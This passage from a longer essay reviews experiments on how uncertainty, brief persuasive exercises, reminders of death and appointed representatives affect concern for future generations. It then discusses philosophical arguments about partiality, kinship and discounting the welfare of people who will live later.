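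Uncertainty therefore reduces concern, but only modestly, and the correlation between certainty and concern exaggerates the effect. The researchers' statistical model predicted that 33 points more certainty would come with about 16 or 17 points more agreement with longtermism, more than twice the actual difference.

Law and colleagues tested whether some people feel uncertain because they don't care much about the future and want an excuse to ignore it. They had 1,098 people complete either an exercise promoting longtermism or one about drinking water on a hike. The longtermism exercise raised agreement with longtermist statements from 61.3 to 65.4, but left certainty almost unchanged (62.7, compared with 61.8). The researchers conclude that lack of concern doesn't make people feel uncertain.

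The experiment changed beliefs too little to rule out that caring more about the future makes people more certain they can help. The exercise raised agreement with longtermism by only 0.14 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation of about 0.49 between agreement and certainty came from concern affecting certainty, certainty would have risen by only about 0.07 standard deviations, which is within the study's margin of error.

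### What remains when both lives are equally certain

In one of the six studies, 489 people chose between saving one life now and saving one life in the future. When both options had a 50% chance of success, the typical participant chose the person alive now. So some preference for the present remains even when the number of lives and the chance of success are the same.

To measure this preference, Law and colleagues fixed the chance of saving one person at 50% and varied the chance of saving the other. Participants valued a 50% chance of saving someone now as much as a 58.4% chance of saving someone in 100 years. If they multiplied the value of each life by the chance of saving it, a life in 100 years was worth 50/58.4, or about 86%, of a life now. In the reverse task, they valued a 50% chance of saving someone in 100 years as much as a 36.5% chance of saving someone now, which implies that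 the future life was worth 73% of a life now.

| Years ahead | Value of a future life when its chance varied | Value of a future life when the present life's chance varied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 44% |

These values are far higher than those from the life-saving surveys. For a life in 100 years, they correspond to a yearly discount rate of 0.16% to 0.31%, compared with 3.8% for the median respondent in Cropper and colleagues' survey. The surveys were decades apart and used different questions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to uncertainty.

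The new values may also be too high. Law and colleagues could calculate a switching point only for people who changed their choice exactly once. When the future life's chance varied, only 154 of the 489 participants did so for every period. If many of the others always chose the living person, which seems likely given the typical choice at equal odds, leaving them out makes the sample look more impartial than it was. In the reverse task, 358 people had clear switching points, and the values were lower.

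Participants also don't seem to have multiplied the number of lives by the chance of saving them. In another study, 499 people made the same choices, except that the future option would save ten people. Someone who values a life in 100 years at 86% of a life now should need only about a 6% chance of saving ten such people to match a 50% chance of saving one person today. On average, participants needed 51.8%. Taken literally, this values each future life at just under 10% of a present one, rather than 86%, so the method's estimate depends on how many people the future option would save.

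Most participants were probably paying more attention to the percentages than to the number of lives. The results are good evidence that they favoured the living person, but not of how much more they valued a present life than a future one. The results also don't establish Law and colleagues' claim that uncertainty has a special, multiplying effect on future lives. A participant who values a future life at 80% of a present one will want a 62.5% chance of saving the future life to match a 50% chance of saving the present one, even if she treats uncertainty the same way for both.

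Fixing the chance of success doesn't remove every kind of uncertainty. Participants may not have believed that anyone could know the chance of saving a person in 100,000 years. Even if they did, they may have been unsure how good that person's life would be. Persson and colleagues discuss a theory in which people estimate the value of later outcomes by imagining them, and trust their estimates less the further ahead they look. People then rely more on their prior expectations and react less to what the outcome offers, so they seem to discount the future even if they have no time preference.

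The remaining decline does count against pure time preference at a constant rate. At 0.16% a year, a life in 1,000 years would be worth about 21% of a life now, and a life in 100,000 years practically nothing. Participants' choices implied values of 83% and 76%. They distinguished much more between the living and people born in the next century than between people born a thousand and a hundred thousand years from now. This would happen if every future person seems like a stranger, but also if people are insensitive to very large numbers of years. Law and colleagues didn't measure how close participants felt to the people they could save, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

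## What raises concern for future people, and at whose expense

If people do less for future generations because those generations feel remote, then changing how people think about them should raise concern. Whether this works also affects how much we can conclude from surveys. If five minutes of reading changes a woman's concern for people born in 2200, her survey answer isn't a settled preference. A rise in her concern may also come at the expense of her family, living strangers or herself.

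### Two short exercises

*Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 8,775 people in total. In the first, with 1,582 Americans, one group did a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. They imagined that their water bottle had shattered on a hiking path and that they could hear a child coming. They said whether they would pick up the pieces, then read that it makes no difference whether the child will cut herself in a week, a decade or a century. Next, they read three principles: that future lives have as much value as present ones, that a great many people will live after us, and that we have a duty to protect them. They then spent two or three minutes writing about what they could do for future people.

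A second group imagined leading a committee that a new law had set up to protect future generations. They read the same principles and wrote a short speech. The control group did neither exercise.

All participants then rated longtermist statements and placed 30 people and things on the Moral Expansiveness Scale. The thought experiment raised intergenerational concern by 0.36 standard deviations and the committee exercise by 0.22. Both raised ratings of future people on the Moral Expansiveness Scale by about 0.25. Ratings of family and other ingroup members did not change significantly, and the committee exercise raised ratings of living outgroups from 1.79 to 1.93 out of 3.

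These effects are small. With a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, if we randomly picked one person who did the exercise and one who didn't, the one who did it would rate future people higher about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the exercise had no effect.

Dropout may also have inflated the measured effect of the committee exercise. Only 439 people completed it, compared with 578 in the control group, and the gap was wider in the second experiment. Law and colleagues suspect that many participants dropped out because the task was tiring. Those who stayed to write a speech may have cared more about the future to begin with. The thought experiment lost far fewer people, so its results are more reliable.

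Because the control group had no task, the experiments can't show whether the argument about harm made the difference or whether spending a few minutes thinking about the future in any way would have had the same effect. The questionnaire on intergenerational concern also overlaps with the exercises. Participants read that we have a duty to protect future people and then rate very similar statements. The Moral Expansiveness Scale is a better test because only four of its 30 items are about future people.

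### Unlimited ratings and a fixed budget

People can rate one group higher on the Moral Expansiveness Scale without rating another lower, so in their second experiment, Law and colleagues gave 1,588 Americans 100 "moral concern points" each to divide. The table shows the average division. The last row is 100 minus the sum of the other three.

| Recipients | No exercise | Thought experiment | Committee |
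|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and acquaintances | 65.9 | 62.8 | 61.4 |
| Strangers and people in need | 10.7 | 10.7 | 11.1 |
| Animals and plants | 14.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Future generations, plus non-living things | 8.8 | 10.7 | 11.2 |

Participants' family and friends lost 3.1 points after the thought experiment and 4.5 after the committee exercise. A little over half of those points went to the last row, and most of the rest went to animals and plants, whose gain could be due to chance. Strangers and people in need lost no points, contrary to what critics of longtermism fear. Family and friends still received more than five times as many points as all future generations together.

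When people divide a fixed total of points, giving fewer to family need not mean caring less about them. Suppose a woman has 66 units of concern for people close to her and 34 for everything else. If the 34 rises to 41 and the 66 stays the same, the share for people close to her falls from 66% to 62%. That would fit the first experiment, in which ratings of ingroup members could have fallen but didn't. Her division of points is better evidence of what she would put first if time or money were short than of how much she cares.

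The third experiment used only the thought experiment, with 5,605 people in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Participants were much readier to agree with longtermist statements than to change their priorities. Agreement rose by 6 points, from about 70 out of 100. But future generations' share of the fixed budget rose by only one point, from about 10, while the share for people close to the participant fell by 1.9. When each country was analysed separately, the gain for future generations was statistically significant in only three of the five.

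Some of that extra point may have gone to participants' own grandchildren rather than to strangers, because the total included generations less than 100 years ahead.

Question wording is a bigger problem for interpreting surveys than whether respondents have recently heard an argument for longtermism. In the studies of uncertain life-saving, changing the future option from one life to ten cut the implied value of each future life by almost nine-tenths. Neither of the two exercises had nearly as large an effect.

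### Donations and effort

Giving a rating required no sacrifice, and after either exercise participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. Law and colleagues reply that many people think it misguided to put future generations ahead of present needs, so a wish to look good might work against the effect. This is not very convincing, because participants may want to please the researchers even if other people would disapprove of their answers.

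Their better reply is that similar exercises have increased donations. In *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (2024), Syropoulos, Law and Young showed some participants the first ten minutes of a lecture by MacAskill and had others read four pages of his book. In the first of three experiments, the lecture raised agreement with longtermist statements by 0.43 standard deviations, and the book excerpt raised it by 0.21.

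In the second experiment, 969 participants learned that one of them would receive $10 and could give part of it to the Long-Term Future Fund, a longtermist charity. Both the lecture and the reading, which now included a written reflection, raised donations by about 0.2 standard deviations. The money was real, but because only one participant would receive it, promising the whole prize cost each person about one cent on average. The reading did not significantly change beliefs, so perhaps writing the reflection made people feel they ought to give, whether or not the argument had persuaded them.

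The third experiment measured willingness to give effort instead of money. Its 844 participants could agree to search up to 15 pages of numbers for ones with an odd first digit and an even second digit. Each page they completed would earn the charity between 10 and 30 cents. The control group watched a lecture on another philosophical topic, which made the comparison fairer. Agreement with longtermism was about 5 points higher after MacAskill's lecture, but participants in both groups agreed to do about 3.4 pages on average. With this many participants, the experiment had roughly an 83% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on donations.

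The two groups did the same amount of work, so the experiment provides little evidence that the lecture made anyone try harder. Syropoulos and colleagues infer that the lecture increased effort indirectly, by changing beliefs, because people who agreed more with longtermism took on more pages. But generous people might both agree more and take on more pages, with or without the lecture.

In all of these experiments, researchers measured the effects immediately and did not check whether participants gave or voted differently a month later. There is also reason for caution because some findings about short messages in environmental psychology, a neighbouring field, did not hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. FORRT, a project that keeps an online record of replications, lists failed replications of *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, which tested moral appeals about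 the environment, and of *Past-focused environmental comparisons promote proenvironmental outcomes for conservatives*.

### Death and legacy

In a 2006 chapter, *Legacies, Immortality, and the Future*, Wade-Benzoni predicted that people reminded of their own death would do more for future generations than for needy people alive today. She reasoned that such a reminder makes people want something of themselves to last, and that people who will outlive them can provide this better than their contemporaries can.

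*It's Only a Matter of Time* (Wade-Benzoni, Tost and colleagues, 2012) tested the prediction in two experiments. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Fear of Death Prompts Leaders to Look Towards the Future*, 54 students in the first experiment read an article about either a fatal aircraft accident or a mathematician. They then entered a $1,000 lottery and could set aside part of any winnings for a charity that helped people either now or in the future. Those who had read about the accident gave an average of $236 to the future-oriented charity and $40 to the present-oriented one. The other students gave far more to the present-oriented charity.

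A blog post by MarketSmart, a fundraising company, reports that the control group gave an average of $258 to present needs and $100 to future ones. It also reports $81 instead of $40 for the students who had read about death, and describes the procedure differently, so its figures may not be reliable. If they are roughly right, the reminder of death reduced gifts to people in need now by more than it raised gifts to people in the future. The extra concern would then have come at the expense of people alive today, unlike in the experiments with 100 points.

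The reversal is striking, but the experiment was small. If the researchers divided the 54 students evenly between two articles and two charities, each average rests on 13 or 14 people, and one student promising the full $1,000 instead of nothing would raise it by more than $70. In the second experiment, 71 people imagined being vice-president of an energy company and deciding how to share a new energy source. Those who had read about death again favoured future recipients, and the more connected they felt to the recipients, the more they allocated, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy*.

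Later research partly supports this result. In *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, Kelley and Schmeichel had 118 people think about death or about something else, and those who thought about death discounted delayed rewards less. This is not a replication, because the rewards were for the participants themselves. It also suggests another explanation for the earlier result, that thinking about death makes any later benefit more attractive, whoever receives it.

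Larger studies have tested the desire to leave a legacy without using an article about death. *The Andrew Carnegie Effect* (Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni, 2024) reports four preregistered studies with 3,656 people. Participants who considered how their lives would affect future generations allocated more of their wealth to causes that benefit society. In one study, 23% of them pledged money to a charity, compared with 15% of controls, according to the British Psychological Society's *Could reminding the rich of their legacy encourage charitable giving?* In another, they were more likely to give a $1 bonus to charity than to put it towards their own children's future. As with the 100 points, the gift came at the family's expense, though it was only a dollar.

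Similarly, *How will I be remembered?* (2015) reports that prompting people to think about their legacy increased donations to an environmental charity. These results make it more plausible that a wish to be remembered motivates people, but choosing between society and one's children is different from choosing between people in need now and people in need later. Also, a charity that benefits society may spend all its money on people alive today.

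People care more about their legacy when they pass on something bad. *Leaving a legacy* (Wade-Benzoni, Sondak and Galinsky, 2010) found in six experiments that people who divided burdens between generations were more generous to later ones, and felt more guilt and responsibility, than people who divided benefits. People may therefore express more concern for future generations in a survey about nuclear waste than in one about oil reserves.

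### Speaking for those who come later

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, gave one person in each group the job of representing future generations, rather than trying to change what people believe about them. Students at a Japanese university played in groups of three, which took turns one after another in a chain. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to share the chosen sum. The first group in a chain could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next group, and the loss carried over to later groups. If it took the smaller sum, the next group had the same choice.

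In seven of the twelve chains, one member of every group was instructed to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow. This representative's pay still depended on the group's decision, so doing the job well could mean earning less. Groups with a representative chose the sustainable option 60% of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28% (7 of 25) for groups without one. Players in groups that chose the sustainable option gave up an average of 300 yen each of their own pay.

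The other members of the representatives' groups changed too. By the end of the discussion, 54% of them supported the sustainable option, compared with 70% of the representatives and 28% of players in groups without a representative. The groups with representatives also argued for longer, nearly six minutes on average instead of three and a half.

A representative made the most difference in groups that included someone who was not "prosocial", meaning inclined to seek good and equal outcomes for everyone. None of the nine such groups without a representative chose the sustainable option, but 13 of the 21 with one did. Among groups of three prosocial players, 7 of 16 chose it without a representative and 8 of 14 with one, too close to establish a difference. But nine groups is a small sample, and players answered the questions about prosociality after the game, which could have influenced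 their answers.

Each group could see on a whiteboard what the earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 decisions were not independent. If each chain counts as one observation, the averages are still 60% and 28%, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. This still supports the result, but less strongly than 60 independent decisions would.

Kamijo and colleagues acknowledge that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want, which would exaggerate the effect. The students could also see members of later groups in the waiting room, so they were representing real people who were already alive. Researchers have since used the method outside the laboratory. In *Future Design Research*, Kobayashi describes a 2015 request to draw up a plan for the Japanese town of Yahaba that would run until 2060, long enough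 to affect many residents not yet born.

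## Whether distance justifies caring less

A few minutes of reading can raise people's concern for future generations, but that doesn't show they cared too little before. Most philosophers who have written about distance in time think people did care too little, and their argument builds on an older one about distance in space.

### From distance in space to distance in time

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. For example, someone walking past a shallow pond should wade in to save a drowning child, even if it ruins his clothes. Singer saw no relevant difference between that child and one starving thousands of miles away, since hunger is just as bad at a distance, even if help may be less likely to arrive.

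Parfit (1981), in *An attack on the social discount rate*, rejected the usual justifications for discounting the later effects of public projects. He developed his argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and, with the economist Tyler Cowen, in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). Combined with Singer's, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People who can prevent great suffering at little cost to themselves have a strong reason to do so.
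2. Distance in space does not in itself weaken that reason.
3. Distance in time is no more relevant than distance in space.
4. So if help would do as much good and is as likely to work, there is as much reason to give it to someone born in 200 years as to someone alive today.

Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* (2025), offers a case that supports the third premise. The whole universe freezes at midnight for a thousand years and then carries on, without anyone noticing. Your partner's birthday tomorrow is now a thousand years away, but you have no less reason to buy a present. The case convincingly shows that time alone is no reason to care less. But everyone in it wakes up with the same family and friends, so it leaves open whether something that usually comes with distance in time, such as weaker ties, is a reason to care less.

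One can reject time preference without being a utilitarian, that is, without thinking that people should always produce the greatest total welfare. John Rawls, one of utilitarianism's best-known critics, held that a "mere difference of location in time" is no rational ground for caring more or less about something, as *Values in Time Discounting* notes. Discounting also has extreme results over long periods. At 5% a year, one death next year counts for as much as about 285 million deaths in 400 years. (Cowen and Parfit's own figure was over a billion, which would take about 425 years.)

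The impartial conclusion can be extreme too, because it counts a future person as much as a present one, and far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Greaves and MacAskill put the expected number at a quadrillion or more, even if there is only a 1% chance that humanity lasts for another billion years. Mogensen (2021), in *Moral demands and the far future*, points out that utilitarianism then seems to put the long-term future ahead of helping people who are poor today, the cause Singer was arguing for. *Positive Social Time Preference*, a book chapter, calls the consequences of a zero rate of time preference either absurd or extremely radical. Such consequences are a good reason to ask what the argument's premises leave out, though they don't refute it.

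### What ties to particular people justify

The philosopher Simon Caney argues that a person's place in time can't lower her moral status, because it doesn't make her less deserving or her needs less pressing. These premises leave out relationships. Mogensen (2019) replies in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?* that caring less about someone need not mean giving her a lower status. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think that she has a higher moral status than other people or that everyone else should put her first.

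A father has a reason to care for his daughter that strangers don't share, because it depends on his relationship to her. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative. Someone's pain, however, gives everyone a reason to help, and they call that kind of reason agent-neutral. Partialists hold that family, friendship and shared community all provide agent-relative reasons. On their view, a father who cared no more about his own daughter than about any other child would be failing her, even if he was being fair.

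Impartialists can accept most of this behaviour but explain it differently. Children do better when particular adults look after them, so it may be best for everyone if parents put their own children first. Partialists reply that this gets the parent's reason wrong. Bernard Williams famously objected that a man who rescues his wife both because she is his wife and because morality permits it in such situations has had "one thought too many".

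Partialists also disagree about which relationships matter. LaFollette (2017), in *Kinship and intimacy*, distinguishes blood relationships from intimate ones, in which people trust each other, care for each other and seek each other's company. Nobody alive today can be intimate with a descendant who will be born in 2200. If only intimacy justifies partiality, concern for descendants should fall to the level owed to strangers within a few generations and stay there.

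### A daughter and five strangers

Suppose a mother can reach only one of two sinking boats, one carrying her daughter and the other five strangers. The impartial argument implies that she should save the five, unless a general rule that lets parents save their own children would do more good. Partialists think she may save her daughter, and many think she must. Few people would blame her for saving her daughter, which supports the partialists, though an impartialist can say that she did wrong and still forgive her. If the other boat held a vaccine that would save five million strangers, even most partialists would hesitate, because her tie to her daughter outweighs numbers only up to a point.

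Suppose the five strangers will be born in 2200, and the mother can spend her savings on either her daughter's medical treatment or theirs. A partialist would give the same answer as before, because the mother has a tie to her daughter and none to the strangers, whenever they live.

But partiality gives the mother no reason to choose one living stranger over five unborn ones, because she has no special tie to any of them. It would give her no reason to favour the living stranger even if the numbers were equal.

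| Choice | Whom the mother's family tie favours |
|---|---|
| Her daughter or a living stranger | Her daughter |
| Her daughter or a stranger born in 200 years | Her daughter |
| A future grandchild or a living stranger | The grandchild, though not yet born |
| A living stranger or a stranger born in 200 years | Neither |

A tie to a community works similarly. Someone who thinks she owes more to her compatriots has a reason to favour living compatriots over living foreigners. If her country will still exist in 2200, she may also have a reason to favour its future citizens over foreigners alive today.

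Economists' usual way of discounting welfare is almost the reverse of partiality. *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* (Kelleher 2024) describes a policy that takes one unit of welfare from a living person and gives one unit to someone else. In the standard model, this is neither better nor worse than doing nothing if the recipient is also alive now, but worse if the recipient lives in the future. The model therefore does two things that partiality doesn't support: it treats a mother's daughter and a stranger as equals if both are alive, and it gives a stranger's welfare less weight the later that stranger lives.

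Climate change will do most of its harm in poorer countries. A rich country could spend money on cutting emissions, which would mainly help people who will live in those countries later, or on clean water and schools for people who live there now. Mogensen observes that both groups are equally unrelated to most of the rich country's citizens, so family ties give those citizens no reason to favour either group. They may have other reasons to help the living first, for example if people living now are poorer or if helping them has more reliable results.

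### Discounting for kinship

Nicholas Stern, who otherwise rejected pure time preference, wrote that one ethical argument for it had "some traction". The argument starts from the fact that the next generation are our children (or nephews and nieces), the one after that our grandchildren, and so on. If it is permissible to care more about closer relatives, it may also be permissible to care less about each later generation than about the one before. Mogensen, who gave a talk on the argument, calls this discounting for kinship. On this view, time matters only because people born later are usually more distant relatives.

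Parfit did not deny that people may discount for kinship, but he argued that this could not justify economists' usual discount rate. His first objection was that special ties make no difference when someone inflicts grave harm. His second was that a discount based on kinship can't keep a constant rate. Everyone owes some concern to complete strangers, and kinship adds to it. Only the added concern can shrink over the generations, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today.

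Mogensen accepts that the discount rate must fall, but doesn't think this is a serious problem. Many economists insist on a constant rate because a falling one leads to predictable changes of mind. Suppose a stranger counts for 1 and one's own child for 101, and that the extra 100 halves with each further generation. People today would rather help three people in the eleventh generation than two in the tenth, since they feel almost equally distant from both. But the ninth generation would rather help the two, who are their children, than the three, who are their grandchildren.

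The philosopher John Broome considers such reversals incoherent and thinks they have no place in policy. Mogensen replies that a person who believes one thing today and the opposite tomorrow may be inconsistent, but two people who disagree are not. Later decision-makers will be different people with different children, so there is no reason to expect them to have the same priorities. Mogensen seems right that such reversals aren't irrational, but they can still be wasteful. If one generation starts a project and the next abandons it, nobody benefits, and an earlier generation that foresees this may try to limit its successors' choices.

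Mogensen then adds three limits of his own. The most important follows from Parfit's point about strangers. A constant discount rate of 1.5% a year would give a person living in 500 years 1/1,710 of the weight of a person today. Kinship could justify such a low weight only if we also valued one member of our own group as much as 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen thinks would be excessive loyalty to one's clan. He also argues that kinship gives no reason to discount strangers by date, and that no single rate could apply to everyone because people have different relatives.

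Mogensen suggests that the weight should probably never fall below 1/500. A weight that low allows a good deal of favouritism, but it doesn't remove the claims of people in the far future. If a quadrillion people will live in the future, and each counts for 1/500 as much as a person alive today, together they still count for about 250 times as much as the present eight billion. Mogensen acknowledges that kinship therefore wouldn't protect the present generation from great sacrifices.

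### Individual descendants and whole generations

Mogensen doesn't calculate how fast kinship fades, and he leaves open whether it depends on genes or on social relationships. A simple genetic calculation, which is not his, gives a surprising result. A child inherits half of each parent's genes, and a grandchild inherits about a quarter of each grandparent's, so relatedness halves with every generation. If a generation lasts 30 years, the yearly rate is

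ln(2) / 30 ≈ 0.023, or about 2.3%

This discount rate, about 2.3% a year, is higher than the 1.5% that Mogensen found excessive. Over 500 years it would reduce a descendant's moral weight to about 1/104,000 of its starting value, so it can apply only to the extra concern that relatives receive, not to the concern owed to everybody.

However, if everyone has two children, the number of descendants doubles each generation while their relatedness halves. The table again gives a stranger a weight of 1 and a child a weight of 101.

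| Generation | Relatedness of each descendant | Number of descendants | Total relatedness | Weight of each descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 101 |
| Grandchildren | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 51 |
| Great-grandchildren | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 26 |
| Seventh (210 years) | 1/128 | 128 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Tenth (300 years) | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | 1.2 |

The woman with $1,000 may therefore care much less about any one descendant in 2200 than about her own child, but she has no genetic reason to care less about that generation of her family as a whole. The extra concern adds up to 200 in every row. If a policy gives each member of a generation the same benefit, kinship is no reason for her to favor an earlier generation.

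The number of her descendants can't double for ever, since after about a thousand years it would be more than eight billion. Long before then, her descendants would begin to marry one another. Each descendant would be related to her in several ways, and the total would stay the same.

The result also depends on family size. If each person has n children, a person's total relatedness to their descendants in generation g is (n/2)^g. With an average of 1.5 children, it falls to about 13% of its original level by the seventh generation, and with three, it grows to about 17 times that level. A decline in concern for a whole generation would then come from birth rates, which are not what economists usually have in mind when they discount for time.

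### When the whole world decides together

Mogensen thinks that two of his three limits disappear if the world makes a decision together, as it might about climate change. He calls this view global collectivism and illustrates it with a case in which Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and an unrelated girl are all drowning. Neither mother can save anyone alone, but together they can save two of the three. Neither has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the unrelated girl, yet it seems clear that together they should save their own two children.

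Everyone now alive may together have a special reason to care about the next generation, because all its members are somebody's children, and less reason to care about later generations. No future people are strangers to humanity as a whole, and each generation can have one weight that applies to all its members.

The limit on excessive loyalty still applies, even though no living person is outside the world community. Mogensen credits a colleague with pointing out that there could have been such people, for instance humans living undiscovered on another planet. How much we may discount future people shouldn't depend on whether such strangers exist, so we should not value a descendant less than we would value one of them.

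Global collectivism is less convincing than the rescue example that inspired it. The mothers in that example favour their own children over a girl related to neither of them, but everyone born in 2200 will be descended from people alive today, just as the next generation will. If we add up genetic ties, as the example might suggest, the total doesn't decline over generations. A child born in the next generation has two parents, each related to her by a half. Someone born three generations later has sixteen great-great-grandparents among people in today's generation, each related to her by a sixteenth, so the total is 1 in both cases.

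Mogensen doesn't make this calculation either, and he could reply that parents bring up their children, and that sixteen faint connections may not add up to anything like parenthood. But that reply requires an account of how a group acquires reasons from its members, which he says he doesn't have. He notes that the reasons can't simply transfer from a member to the group, because a group that includes Hiroko is not itself one of her son's parents.

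Even if global collectivism is correct, it applies to fewer decisions than one might think, because neither a single government nor the woman choosing between a living stranger and one born in 200 years is the world community. The world community may perhaps put its own living members first, as individuals may put themselves first, but Mogensen regards this as permissible rather than obligatory. He draws a similar distinction for families. Most people think a father may buy his son an expensive present, but not that he has to, when a cheaper one would please the son almost as much and the money saved would do far more good for children in extreme poverty. Some favouritism towards close relatives may be a duty, but much less than people commonly allow themselves.

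### Whether living at the same time is a tie

The claim that partiality can't justify favoring a living stranger over an unborn one assumes that being alive at the same time isn't itself a special relationship. Mogensen considers whether it is. Soldiers who fought in the same war may feel solidarity even if they never met, and people who lived through the same decades have also shared an experience. He thinks any reason this gives for favoring contemporaries must be very weak.

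Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends a stronger view. He imagines someone trapped in a bunker with two missiles who can disarm only one. One will kill the 5,000 inhabitants of a town in five days, and the other will kill the 6,000 inhabitants of another town in seventy years. Many of the people he has asked would save the 5,000. If they are right, and only the difference in time explains why, the duty to save people weakens by at least 0.26% a year.

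Informal conversations are weak evidence, and people may assume that seventy years is plenty of time for someone else to disarm the second missile, even if the story says otherwise. In Frederick's survey, 64% of respondents judged a death from pollution in 100 years to be as bad as one next year. Lloyd replies that two deaths can be equally bad even if we have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. That is a fair point, but it needs a reason why the duty should be stronger.

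Lloyd defines a person's region of moral concern as all the events she could still influence. The woman in the bunker and the people who live in the first town in five days' time can influence nearly all the same events, so they share responsibility for almost the same future. People who live seventy years from now cannot influence the decades in between. Lloyd thinks that sharing this responsibility is a relationship, a little like friendship, that strengthens the duty to help.

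This argument avoids the objection that someone who discounts for time should also discount for distance in space. Two people who need rescuing at the same moment share equally large regions with their rescuer wherever they are on Earth. But the relationship seems thin compared with friendship, and Lloyd says that it can hold only between people capable of having moral duties. Babies have none, so his argument seems to give no reason to save a living baby before one who will be born in 200 years, even though many people would feel most inclined to put the present first in such a case.

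Lloyd also agrees that we have a general duty to save people, regardless of any relationship to them, so the discount must level off above zero. He finds it extremely implausible that we should save one person today rather than a billion people, however far in the future they live.

Other ties can make some living foreigners more than strangers. Riedener notes that people may owe more to those who have benefited them or whom they have harmed, and that in a global economy this includes a great many people. But if people today damage the climate for someone born in 2200, they may also owe her compensation. And such ties don't justify caring less about unborn people than about a living stranger one has never dealt with.

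Riedener therefore proposes two different reasons, the first of which is authenticity. He imagines a Zen teacher who spends her life promoting meditation but secretly finds it tedious. Her life is inauthentic because she acts for a value she doesn't appreciate. Riedener thinks we would be in a similar position if we devoted ourselves to people living in a million years, whose friendships, art and virtues we can't imagine. His second reason is that benefiting such people in very indirect ways adds less meaning to our own lives than helping people now.

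These reasons don't apply to most of the future people discussed here, because Riedener uses "far future people" to mean those living perhaps ten thousand or a hundred thousand years from now and counts the next few centuries with the present. Some things that matter to far future people, such as not dying in pain, may still be easy enough for us to appreciate. One may also doubt that what we owe others should depend so much on what makes our own lives authentic or meaningful. Patients from an unfamiliar culture would need treatment just as much if their doctor found no meaning in treating them.

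### A preference with a reason can still be unjust

Greene reaches a conclusion close to the partialists', but for a different reason. He argues that it is arbitrary to favour earlier generations because they are earlier, but not to favour people who feel socially closer, so social bias is the better justification for discounting later people's welfare. Cowen and Parfit had asked readers to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. Greene thinks Cleopatra might well put her own dessert first, but would hardly care whether the victim lived in 1522 or 2022, since both are equally remote from her. She might, however, give it up for a future queen but not for a commoner.

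The example makes it plausible that Cleopatra's preference depends on social distance, but it also shows why social distance isn't enough to justify that preference. If she lets a commoner die for a dessert when she would have saved a queen, her choice is not arbitrary in Greene's sense, because rank explains it, but it is still unjust. Favouring one's own ethnic group can also be unjust, even if a feeling of closeness explains it.

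Greene claims only that social bias is less arbitrary than time bias, and he leaves room for those who want to treat everyone's welfare equally to reject both. It doesn't follow from his claim that we may discount people who feel remote. Partialists justify favouring some people by appealing to relationships that there is reason to value, such as the one between a parent and a dependent child, and they don't think that feeling close to someone is enough. A mother who has grown cold towards her daughter still has special duties to her, and an aristocrat who feels close to other aristocrats doesn't owe them more because of it. A steep social discounting curve is therefore no evidence that discounting is justified.

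Social bias has one advantage over time bias. If the future were endless, no generation could share its resources equally with all the others, so some economists conclude that a small time preference must be acceptable. Greene points out that the same difficulty would arise if infinitely many people were alive at once, and nobody would then think it fair to rank them by physical distance. A preference for people to whom one has some connection would be easier to defend, but only if it were slight.

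### Harming people and failing to help them

A mother may show partiality by saving her drowning daughter instead of five strangers. It is much less clear that she may push a stranger out of a lifeboat to make room for her daughter. Many decisions about later generations are more like the second case because they inflict harm. Parfit imagined one such decision, a risky energy policy, and held that special ties are irrelevant to such harms. Caney has defended a related view that we may discount some future costs and benefits but not violations of human rights.

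Mogensen thinks Parfit is plainly wrong about this, because a special tie can make a difference to the ethics of harm. Many people think you may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one, but not if that one is your own child. Mogensen adds that large policies change who is born, which makes it hard to say that these policies harm anyone, though he accepts that the welfare of whoever is born still matters.

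His trolley case is a successful objection to what Parfit wrote, but it shows only that a tie can strengthen the duty not to harm one's own child, not that the lack of a tie weakens the duty not to harm a stranger. If you may kill one stranger to save five but not to save two, that limit stays the same whether or not you have children. Kinship can't reduce concern for strangers below a certain minimum, and there is every reason to think the same is true of their protection from harm.

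Lloyd observes that most people would require saving more lives to justify sacrificing a friend than a stranger. Some people he has spoken to also think that distance in time weakens the duty not to kill even more than it weakens the duty to save. If killing one stranger today is justified only by saving five others, they think saving four might be enough when both the killing and the rescue will happen in 50 years. Lloyd leaves open whether they are right. Partiality, at least, can't support their view, because the person killed and the four people saved are all strangers who will live at the same time. Anyone facing the same choice in 50 years would also think it wrong to kill one person to save four.

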